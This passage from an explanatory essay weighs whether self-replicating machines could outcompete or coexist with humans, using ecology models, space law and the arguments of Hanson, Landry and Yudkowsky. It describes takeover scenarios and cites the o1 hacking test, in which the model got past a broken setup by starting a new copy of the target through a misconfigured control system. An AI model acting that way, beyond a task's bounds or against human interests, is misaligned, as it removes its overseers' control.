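where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. If colonies at the frontier have G above 1, some of them can launch sooner with fewer seeds and pull ahead. At a stable frontier, therefore, G falls to 1, and settlers move at the highest speed they can sustain without dying out.

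Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one in eight survives. A colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. An impatient colony stays 30 years, launches eight seeds and founds one new colony, so its line advances 10 light-years every 50 years. A patient colony stays 60 years and founds eight new colonies, but its line takes 80 years to advance the same distance. The impatient line therefore reaches stars 1,000 light-years away 3,000 years earlier and takes them.

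Hanson compares the resulting expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Frontier settlers would use resources that support rapid growth and ignore those that yield more slowly, such as most of a star's light. Those left behind would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. This selection wouldn't favour biological settlers, or machines that devoted many resources to anything except speed.

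Several things would weaken this selection. Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. A singleton, a single decision-making order powerful enough to prevent competition at the highest level, could set rules before any settlers left. Digital settlers could also copy their goals exactly, which would leave little variation for selection to act on.

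The number of steps also affects how far goals drift. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes go directly to their targets, so the furthest colonies need be no more than two steps from the home civilisation, too few for much drift. *Space races* makes the same contrast, but notes that competition within a civilisation might still push it towards other strategies. Speed is an advantage even over a single step. Over a billion light-years, ignoring cosmic expansion, a probe launched at 80.8% of the speed of light arrives about 12 million years before one launched at 80%, so a group could wait a million years to build the faster probe and still arrive about 11 million years earlier.

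Settlers with other aims can also race to expand first and pursue those aims later, if the race leaves most resources unused. The bleakest version of Hanson's argument therefore requires many short hops, no enforceable claims, and settlers who still put expansion first after the frontier has moved past them.

### Tipler, Sagan and the missing probes

In 1980 the American physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation with self-replicating probes could explore the whole galaxy in under 300 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old and there are no probes here, so he concluded that no other intelligent civilisation exists in it.

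The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no sensible civilisation would build such probes. Unchecked replication is dangerous, since a 100-tonne machine would need only about 120 doublings to match the mass of all the stars in the Milky Way. Hanson quotes their argument that aggressive civilisations also destroy themselves, so the survivors are "pre-adapted to live with other groups in mutual respect". Sagan and Newman expected these survivors to keep their populations stable and spread slowly.

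Their reply shows why one civilisation might hold back, but it explains the absence of probes only if nearly every civilisation holds back, along with every faction within it. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a few enthusiasts or refugees could launch probes once energy was plentiful. A government that wanted to stop them might have to send its own probes everywhere first. A civilisation could also limit its probes' copying, which would remove some of the danger that worried Sagan and Newman.

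Travel between galaxies makes it harder to explain why we have seen no probes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.57 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If each galaxy had a one-in-a-million chance of sending probes by then, the chance that none had reached us would be exp(−2.57), or about 8%. With a one-in-ten-million chance per galaxy, it would be 77%. Seeing no probes is therefore evidence against frequent expansion, but it is compatible with rare expansion.

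### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reaches a different conclusion from the same absence of visible aliens. It models "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model has three parameters: how often these civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and how many "hard steps" evolution must complete to produce one.

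A hard step in the evolution of advanced life is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to t^n. If n is 6, the middle estimate Hanson and colleagues use in their model, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should then appear far in the future, on planets of small, long-lived stars, and humans look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that "grabby" civilisations, which expand through space, will eventually fill the universe and so set a deadline for other species to appear. Any species that sees an empty sky must have arisen before that deadline.

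"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby (rapidly expanding) civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We wouldn't see them because they expand almost as fast as their light travels. If one began expanding a billion light-years away at 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years before it arrived, compared with 9 billion years at 10% of the speed of light. Anyone in a position to see a fast expander has probably already been overtaken, so most new civilisations see an empty sky.

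This reasoning is consistent, but it can't show that grabby civilisations exist. In the model, the fact that we see none is evidence that they expand fast, but it is equally consistent with there being none. The estimate of 40–50% also depends on the assumption that humanity's date of arrival is typical. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions the idea of hard steps, arguing that changes in Earth's environment may have set the timing of our evolution and that something like humans was a more predictable outcome than the model implies.

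Machines might also expand inconspicuously. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that our failure to detect alien civilisations is much stronger evidence against galaxy-sized energy projects than against quiet machine industry, and recommends searching for small artefacts, for example on the Moon. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that taking over a galaxy discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

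The lack of any sign of alien intelligence is therefore weak evidence about whether machines tend to replace their makers. It does make it less likely that AI often destroys the species that built it and then expands, because those machines should be visible or already here. AI could explain the lack of signs only if it usually stayed at home, stayed hidden, or died out with its makers.

### Would most aliens be machines?

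Some scholars expect that any extraterrestrial intelligence we find will be non-biological. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, argued in 2003 that civilisations tend to improve their intelligence whenever they can, so those that last long enough will probably replace biological brains with artificial ones. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that the biological stage of a technological civilisation may last only a few thousand years, while its machines could survive for billions. They add that machines might prefer to live in space, away from the planets where astronomers look for life.

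The argument depends mainly on how long each stage lasts. Suppose the biological stage lasts 10,000 years and the machine stage a billion. Even if only one civilisation in 1,000 produced lasting machines, machines would account for about 99% of all the time that technological intelligence existed. But the other 999 would never produce them, so Dick, Rees and Livio could be right about what astronomers would find even if machines are unlikely to replace humans. Our own biological stage is the only known example of either.

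### Who would own it?

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation". A country therefore cannot claim an asteroid or grant anyone ownership of land on it.

Several countries do let people own what they extract in space. A 2015 American law entitles US citizens, including companies formed under American law, to own and sell such resources. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws of their own. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean, but the comparison fails when miners would remove a whole planet, as in the case of Mercury.

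An AI can't use either route on its own. It isn't a state, and no country treats an AI as a legal person, so it can't be a citizen or company to which these laws give title. A company directed by software might own extracted metal. But Article VI of the treaty requires governments to authorise and continually supervise private activities in space, and under Article VIII the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it.

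These rules depend on who launched each machine and from where, so they would be hard to apply to machines that copy themselves in space. If a mining robot built 1,000 copies of itself from an asteroid, its owner could plausibly claim the copies as products of the extracted metal, but it is unclear which country would have to register them or pay for any damage they did.

As long as machines in space need chips from Earth, governments can enforce their rules by stopping deliveries. A colony that could make its own parts would be much harder to govern. A court order would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and the machines there could ignore it unless someone had also sent the means to enforce it.

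## Could both kinds of life persist, and would replacement be a loss?

Machine life and biological life could both persist if each ran short of something it needs before taking what the other needs. Settling space would make this easier, but it would give machines no reason to leave Earth alone. Whether replacement would be a loss is a moral question that depends largely on whether the machines would have experiences and on what anyone owes the people already alive.

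### When competitors can coexist

Under the competitive exclusion principle, even a slight advantage lets one species replace another that shares its niche, unless the weaker one finds a different niche. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew pairs of *Paramecium* species, single-celled pond organisms, in glass tubes. In one pair the same species always died out, but in another both survived because one fed near the top of the tube and the other near the bottom.

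Ecologists describe such contests with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which add limits to exponential growth. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population* gives them in this form:

dx1/dt = r1 · x1 · (1 − (x1 + a12·x2) / K1)

dx2/dt = r2 · x2 · (1 − (x2 + a21·x1) / K2)

Let x1 be the number of humans and x2 the number of digital minds. Each r is a population's growth rate when there is plenty of room. Each K is a carrying capacity, the number the environment could support without the other population. The term a12 is the room one digital mind takes from humans, relative to the room one human takes. If a12 is 0.1, ten digital minds crowd out one person. The term a21 measures how much humans crowd out digital minds.

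To find out whether both can last, ecologists ask if each population could recover from very low numbers while the other was at full strength. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* calls this invasion analysis. A few surviving humans among K2 digital minds would multiply at the rate r1 · (1 − a12·K2/K1), which is positive only if

a12 < K1 / K2

By the same reasoning, a few digital minds could multiply among K1 humans only if

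a21 < K2 / K1

Stable coexistence requires both conditions. Together they mean that competition within each species must be stronger than competition between them, as *Can a More Variable Species Win Interspecific Competition?* puts it. One extra digital mind uses up 1/K2 of the room for digital minds and a12/K1 of the room for humans. Humans can persist if the first fraction is larger than the second.

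| | Digital minds can recover from low numbers | Digital minds can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans can recover from low numbers** | Both persist | Humans exclude digital minds |
| **Humans can't recover** | Digital minds exclude humans | Whichever starts well ahead wins |

Growth rates don't appear in either condition. When resources are unlimited, the faster grower eventually holds almost everything. When resources are limited, a population that doubles every year can live alongside a slow one indefinitely, and one that doubles once a century can drive another out.

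Suppose Earth could support either 10 billion humans or a trillion digital minds. Humans survive only if each digital mind takes less than 1% of the room a person needs. If each takes 0.5%, and each person takes as much room from digital minds as another digital mind would, the populations settle at about 5 billion humans and 995 billion digital minds. If each digital mind takes 0.9% instead, only about a billion humans remain.

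People's survival therefore depends on a12 multiplied by K2, the total room that a full population of machines would take from them. More efficient chips might not reduce that total, because machines could run more minds on the same land. Moving the machines to orbit would help, since K2 could then rise without adding pressure on Earth.

The equations treat every effect as fixed and harmful. People currently build and repair all the machines, so more people means more machines, and a21 is negative. Unlike *Paramecium*, humans can also pass laws and make bargains.

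### What the two would compete for

Some human needs overlap with those of machines and others don't.

| Resource | What organisms need it for | What machines need it for | Likely competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight and land | Growing food, habitats | Solar power, factories | Strong if machines filled the deserts and rooftops |
| Fresh water | Drinking, crops | Cooling, making chips | Local, since machines can recycle water |
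| Minerals | Phosphorus and potassium for crops | Silicon, copper and other metals | Weak, except with human industry |
| Oxygen | Breathing | Little, and it corrodes metal | None unless machines change the air |
| A planet that sheds its heat | A moderate climate | Cooling | Strong if energy use grew very large |

The American ecologist David Tilman proposed that when species compete for a single resource, the one that can survive on the lowest level of it wins. On the central estimate of the brain's computation, a digital mind needs less than a third as much sunlight as a person, so machines would probably win a contest for sunlight alone. Two species can coexist on two resources if one species can survive on less of the first and the other on less of the second. For example, if machines ran out of copper while farmland was still plentiful, their numbers would stop growing and leave room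 for people.

Engineers can often find substitutes for a scarce metal, but not for energy. Machines that kept improving would therefore tend to end up limited by energy, which people need too.

Competitors can also divide up places instead of resources. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* explains that differences between places or times can let species coexist that would otherwise exclude each other. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems* applies this theory to people who share the salmon of Cook Inlet, Alaska, and adds that different niches are necessary for coexistence but don't guarantee it. Humans could keep the wet, fertile land while machines took deserts and orbits, as long as something kept the machines there.

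### Landry's toxic conditions

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that nothing could make machines coexist with biological life forever. According to his theory, substrate needs convergence, a self-sufficient machine ecosystem would come under evolutionary pressure to expand and would slowly make Earth uninhabitable for organisms. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it.

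Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* summarises Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*. The argument runs as follows.

1. Carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500 °C, and silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C. Machine life would therefore need heat that kills organisms, and it would do better without the oxygen and water that corrode it.
2. Organisms can't eat machines, but machines can use the atoms in organisms. Only a barrier could keep the two apart.
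3. Machines would have to maintain the barrier, because people would be too weak to. It would have to be perfect for all time, since one self-copying machine that got through could multiply on the other side.
4. Machines would do this only in return for something, and people would have nothing to offer. Machines would do physical and mental work better, and they wouldn't need people in order to reproduce.

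The temperatures are a weak starting point because they apply to making machines, not running them. Yen notes that working hardware runs better in the cold. A steelworks melts iron at about 1,500 °C within sight of people's homes, and its owners try to contain the heat because leaks waste fuel. Similarly, a data centre controls the humidity of its own air, which is far easier than removing more than a million billion tonnes of oxygen from the atmosphere.

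Heat becomes a problem on a large enough scale, whatever machines are made of. Almost all the energy they use ends up as heat, and Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If machines on the ground released another 1% of that, from nuclear reactors or from power beamed down from space, they would be using about 60 times as much energy as humanity does now, and the heat would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2 °C. Energy use that started at humanity's present level and doubled every year would reach that point in about six years. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because much of the light would have warmed the surface anyway. Machines could tolerate much more warming than crops can, although cooling them would also become harder, and they might move the work that produces the most heat into space.

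Differences in chemistry also weaken Landry's argument, because ecologists expect species with different needs to compete less. Yen points out that humans outcompeted chimpanzees, which have very similar bodies to ours, and this suggests that shared needs are the greater danger. Machines with different needs would harm people mainly through pollution and waste heat, which raise a12 even when the two sides share no resource.

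Whether the barrier must be perfect depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a fatal breach stays at 1% per century, there is a 50% chance of one within about 6,900 years, and one is almost certain eventually. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance that a fatal breach ever happens is only about 2%. A breach also needn't be fatal if someone finds the intruder while there are still few copies of it.

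One commenter on Yen's summary objected that step 4 merely restates the familiar problem of getting AI to care about people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives Landry's answer, which is that even a superintelligent system that did care could not predict everything its actions would cause. Some unplanned effects would help certain machine parts spread, so those parts, and the conditions that suit them, would slowly accumulate. The argument depends on the premise that stopping this would take more control than any possible system could have.

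The post says that proving this premise is beyond its scope. When a reader asked for the proof, a defender of the theory replied that people must understand the shape of the argument before the formal reasoning can help them. Another reader doubted that small errors have to build up, since engineers keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by paying for backups and inspections. A defender cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, after two earlier disasters should have made the company more careful. The example shows that control can fail, but airliners still almost never crash. A better reply for the defenders is that an AI might constantly rewrite its own software, which an aircraft doesn't do.

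Yen also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether it is safe. Engineers can still prove that particular programs have particular properties, and run only those programs. Yen replies that a system free to rewrite itself would not keep to the approved programs. That is a good reason not to give a system that freedom, but it doesn't prove that every advanced machine must have it.

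### A little sunlight for Earth

Some people expect machines to be harmless because Earth is so small that machines with the whole Sun to use wouldn't bother with it. Yudkowsky replies, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that having to give up very little to spare Earth isn't a reason to spare it.

The price is easy to work out. At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², and Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Earth's share is therefore

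πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss, but he doesn't hand $77 to everyone who asks.

Machines will spare Earth only if its survival is worth more to them than what they would give up by sparing it. If they place no value on its survival, they won't spare it, however little they would give up. They might value Earth because they cared about something living on it, wanted to trade with people or feared retaliation. Yudkowsky rejects trade as a reason, because machines could probably use the same sunlight to make more of what they wanted than people could. Tractors and cars could do the work of horses more cheaply, and the number of horses and mules in the United States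 fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horse numbers have partly recovered since, mostly because people enjoy riding.

Sparing Earth would take so little of the Sun's energy that machines would do it if they valued Earth's survival at even a billionth of what they could do with the whole Sun. Yudkowsky's conclusion that they won't therefore requires them to be almost completely indifferent to Earth's survival. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepted that machines that don't care about people won't spare the sunlight, but whether machines would care remains in dispute.

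Sparing Earth might take a larger share of the Sun's output than Yudkowsky's figure. In a swarm at Mercury's distance, one collector in 70,000 would have to turn edge-on, and most of the light let through would miss the planet. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune would be about $2.4 million. Before machines had industry in space, sparing Earth's land and energy would mean giving up almost everything they had. People would be in the most danger during this early period, when the Sun's much larger output would make no difference.

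Machines that cared about people could provide for them without using the rest of the solar system. Yudkowsky notes that 8 billion human bodies at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about 4% of humanity's present energy use. Growing their food with plants that store 1% of sunlight would take about 0.05% of the light that reaches Earth, if people could eat the whole plant. But real farms cover more than a third of the world's land, and keeping wild nature alive would take much more than keeping people alive.

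Yudkowsky also has to explain why machines would want all the sunlight. He argues that companies will keep replacing easygoing AI systems with more persistent ones, because persistent systems solve harder problems. His example is o1, an OpenAI model given a hacking test in 2024. The computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but a system can be persistent without wanting unlimited resources. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. Selection would then favour the ambitious one, as in Hendrycks's argument.

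### Farmers and foragers

Hanson expects digital minds to dominate the world without exterminating people. He points out that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers, and that industrial societies haven't exterminated traditional farmers.

Readers of Hanson's blog disputed the history. One argued that foragers survived mainly in places that farmers couldn't reach or didn't want, and that people routinely kill animals that occupy valuable land. The numbers support the critics more than Hanson. Twelve thousand years ago everyone lived by foraging, and well under 1% of people do today. The Hadza of northern Tanzania, one of the best-known groups that still forage, have lost much of their land to herders and farmers. The comparison therefore supports survival with a small share, and only if some places are of little use to machines, as cloudy, wet regions might be for a time.

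Foragers could also take up farming or marry into farming families, and most Europeans still carry some DNA from the foragers who lived in Europe before farming arrived. People wouldn't have the same way out, because they couldn't marry into a population of digital minds.

Hanson answers that AI systems won't arrive like invaders from another continent, because people will make and teach them. His critics reply that the concern for people that AI systems gain this way may not last under strong competition. If each generation of AI kept 90% of the previous one's concern, about 35% would be left after ten generations. Exact copying could preserve it, but systems that never changed might lose to others that redesigned themselves.

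### Symbiosis and merging

Competitors can become partners. About 2 billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside another cell, and its descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with most of their usable energy. The partnership has lasted because neither side can now live alone. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes of their own, compared with thousands in many free-living bacteria, so the smaller partner survived by giving up nearly all its independence.

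Some people hope to merge with machines so that there is no clear line between the two populations. Landry's supporters reply that the organic parts would slow the hybrid down, so competition would remove them. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how strong this pressure could be. If a hybrid passes a fraction b of its work through a brain and does the rest s times as fast, its overall speed, compared with a brain alone, is

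1 / (b + (1 − b) / s)

| Share of work done by the brain | Overall speed if the machine part is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| None | 1,000 times |

A hybrid that gives its brain a tenth of the work is a hundred times slower than a machine with no brain. This comparison assumes that the machine part could do the brain's work equally well. If brains remained better at something, or used less energy for it, hybrids could keep doing that work, much as computers still combine general-purpose processors with specialised AI chips. Some AI systems might also want experiences that only living tissue can provide, though nobody knows whether such experiences exist.

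Merging could still protect people who don't need to compete. Someone who lives on investments can keep a slow brain for as long as the investments last. A person who replaced their brain bit by bit to keep up might end up as a digital mind with human memories, and philosophers disagree about whether that person would have survived.

### A power that could stop the race

Each of these arrangements could fail because somebody gains by breaking it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers what might happen if nobody can prevent such breaches. In one scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs until nothing conscious is left. In another, minds that only work outcompete those that spend time on love, humour and play. Technology and wealth could keep growing in both scenarios.

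Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a power with no rivals, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It wouldn't have to run everything, but it would have to change which types of mind prosper, for example by taxing those that only expand.

Suppose minds devoted to expansion grow by 20% a year, while others grow by 15% because they spend something on a good life. Taking a quarter of the expanders' growth would leave both groups at 15%, and selection between them would stop. But if expanders with just 1% of all resources escaped the tax, they would hold half of everything after

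t = ln(99 / 1) / (0.20 − 0.15) ≈ 92 years

A singleton would therefore need to monitor nearly everything that might grow, and to act before settlers left for other stars.

That much power is dangerous. Bad governments usually end because they lose a war, their people leave or their rulers die. A singleton would have no foreign enemies, its people would have nowhere to flee, and a digital ruler need not die. If its goals were wrong, nobody might be able to correct them. A narrower agreement would carry less risk. Governments could jointly control advanced chips and launches into deep space while competing over everything else. Such an agreement would be easier to escape, so it would protect people's freedom better but restrain expanders less reliably.

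### Would replacement be a loss?

Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, heirs to its culture if not its genes. On that view, replacement could be a kind of inheritance. The philosopher Émile Torres discusses a related puzzle in *Emile P Torres on ethics of human* (2023). If "human" means *Homo sapiens* and any descendants we might have, our species could vanish without human extinction. Evolution would turn *Homo sapiens* into something else over the next million years anyway. Calling machines our descendants therefore doesn't settle whether it would be good for them to replace us.

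Barnett thinks the most important question is whether humans are disempowered violently or peacefully. In the violent case, AI systems kill people or take their property. In the peaceful case, humanity's share of wealth and power shrinks, but people stay safe and may become richer. He compares this to the landed aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which lost its dominance while many of its members stayed wealthy. A critic replied that other classes overtook the aristocrats by earning wages and saving, whereas copied minds would earn barely enough to keep running. In that case, peaceful disempowerment might happen only if people chose to give AI systems capital or the law raised the systems' pay.

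Barnett also argues that it is wrong to deny a sophisticated mind its freedom merely because it isn't biological. He asks readers to imagine a law that forces genetically engineered children to serve their parents' wishes and lets the parents rewrite the children's minds if they disobey. Most people would find this horrifying. The comparison is powerful, but much less so if AI systems have no experiences or interests of their own.

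Nobody knows whether machine successors would be conscious. In *Does digital or "traditional" sentience dominate in expectation?*, Vinding reports the philosopher David Pearce's view that the separate bits of a digital computer cannot combine into a unified experience. Barnett thinks consciousness probably serves a purpose in animals, so machines that do similar things may have it too. Vinding adds that future minds could be artificial without being digital, for example if engineers built them from brain tissue. Doubts about digital computers therefore don't show that every possible successor would lack experience.

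However, competition might favour the wrong kind of mind. If experience depended on brain-like hardware, whose contents are harder to copy, minds without experience would spread faster. Vinding argues elsewhere on his site that an unconscious system couldn't fully understand suffering or ethics. He may be right, but such understanding might not help a system win resources.

For someone who cares only about total well-being, even a small chance that machines are conscious can matter a great deal. If machines were 1,000 times as numerous as people and had a 1% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious machines would be ten times the number of humans. The same arithmetic applies to suffering, so a trillion minds working without rest for bare subsistence could make the future worse. Whether replacement would be a loss therefore depends as much on how the machines lived as on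 whether they felt anything.

Many people reject this way of counting because it treats those alive today as replaceable. Raising two happy children, for example, doesn't excuse a murder. One commenter on the LessWrong post *On eating the Sun* expects most people in any roughly democratic future to want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and many to want children. If those wishes have moral weight, they keep it however good the machines' lives are.

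The views differ most clearly when nobody is killed. For example, if every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of 8 billion would fall to almost zero in about 1,000 years.

| What happens | If total well-being matters | If existing people's claims come first | If humanity matters for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious machines with good lives kill everyone | Possibly a gain | A grave wrong | A loss |
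| People die out by choice and conscious machines with good lives remain | Possibly a gain | Probably no wrong | A loss |
| People die out by choice and machines without experience remain | A near-total loss | A wrong only if someone misled or pressured them | A loss |

Even Yudkowsky isn't opposed to machine successors in principle, though he and Nate Soares object to rushing to build them. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review of their book, quotes a footnote in which they write that life from Earth, including superhuman machine minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder".

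A delay of 1,000 years would lose very little on a cosmic scale, because the expansion of the universe would put out of range fewer than one in a million of the galaxies now within reach. Someone who hoped for machine successors could therefore wait to find out whether those machines would be conscious. People alive today have more to lose from a long delay. About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might live longer if advanced AI improved medicine sooner.
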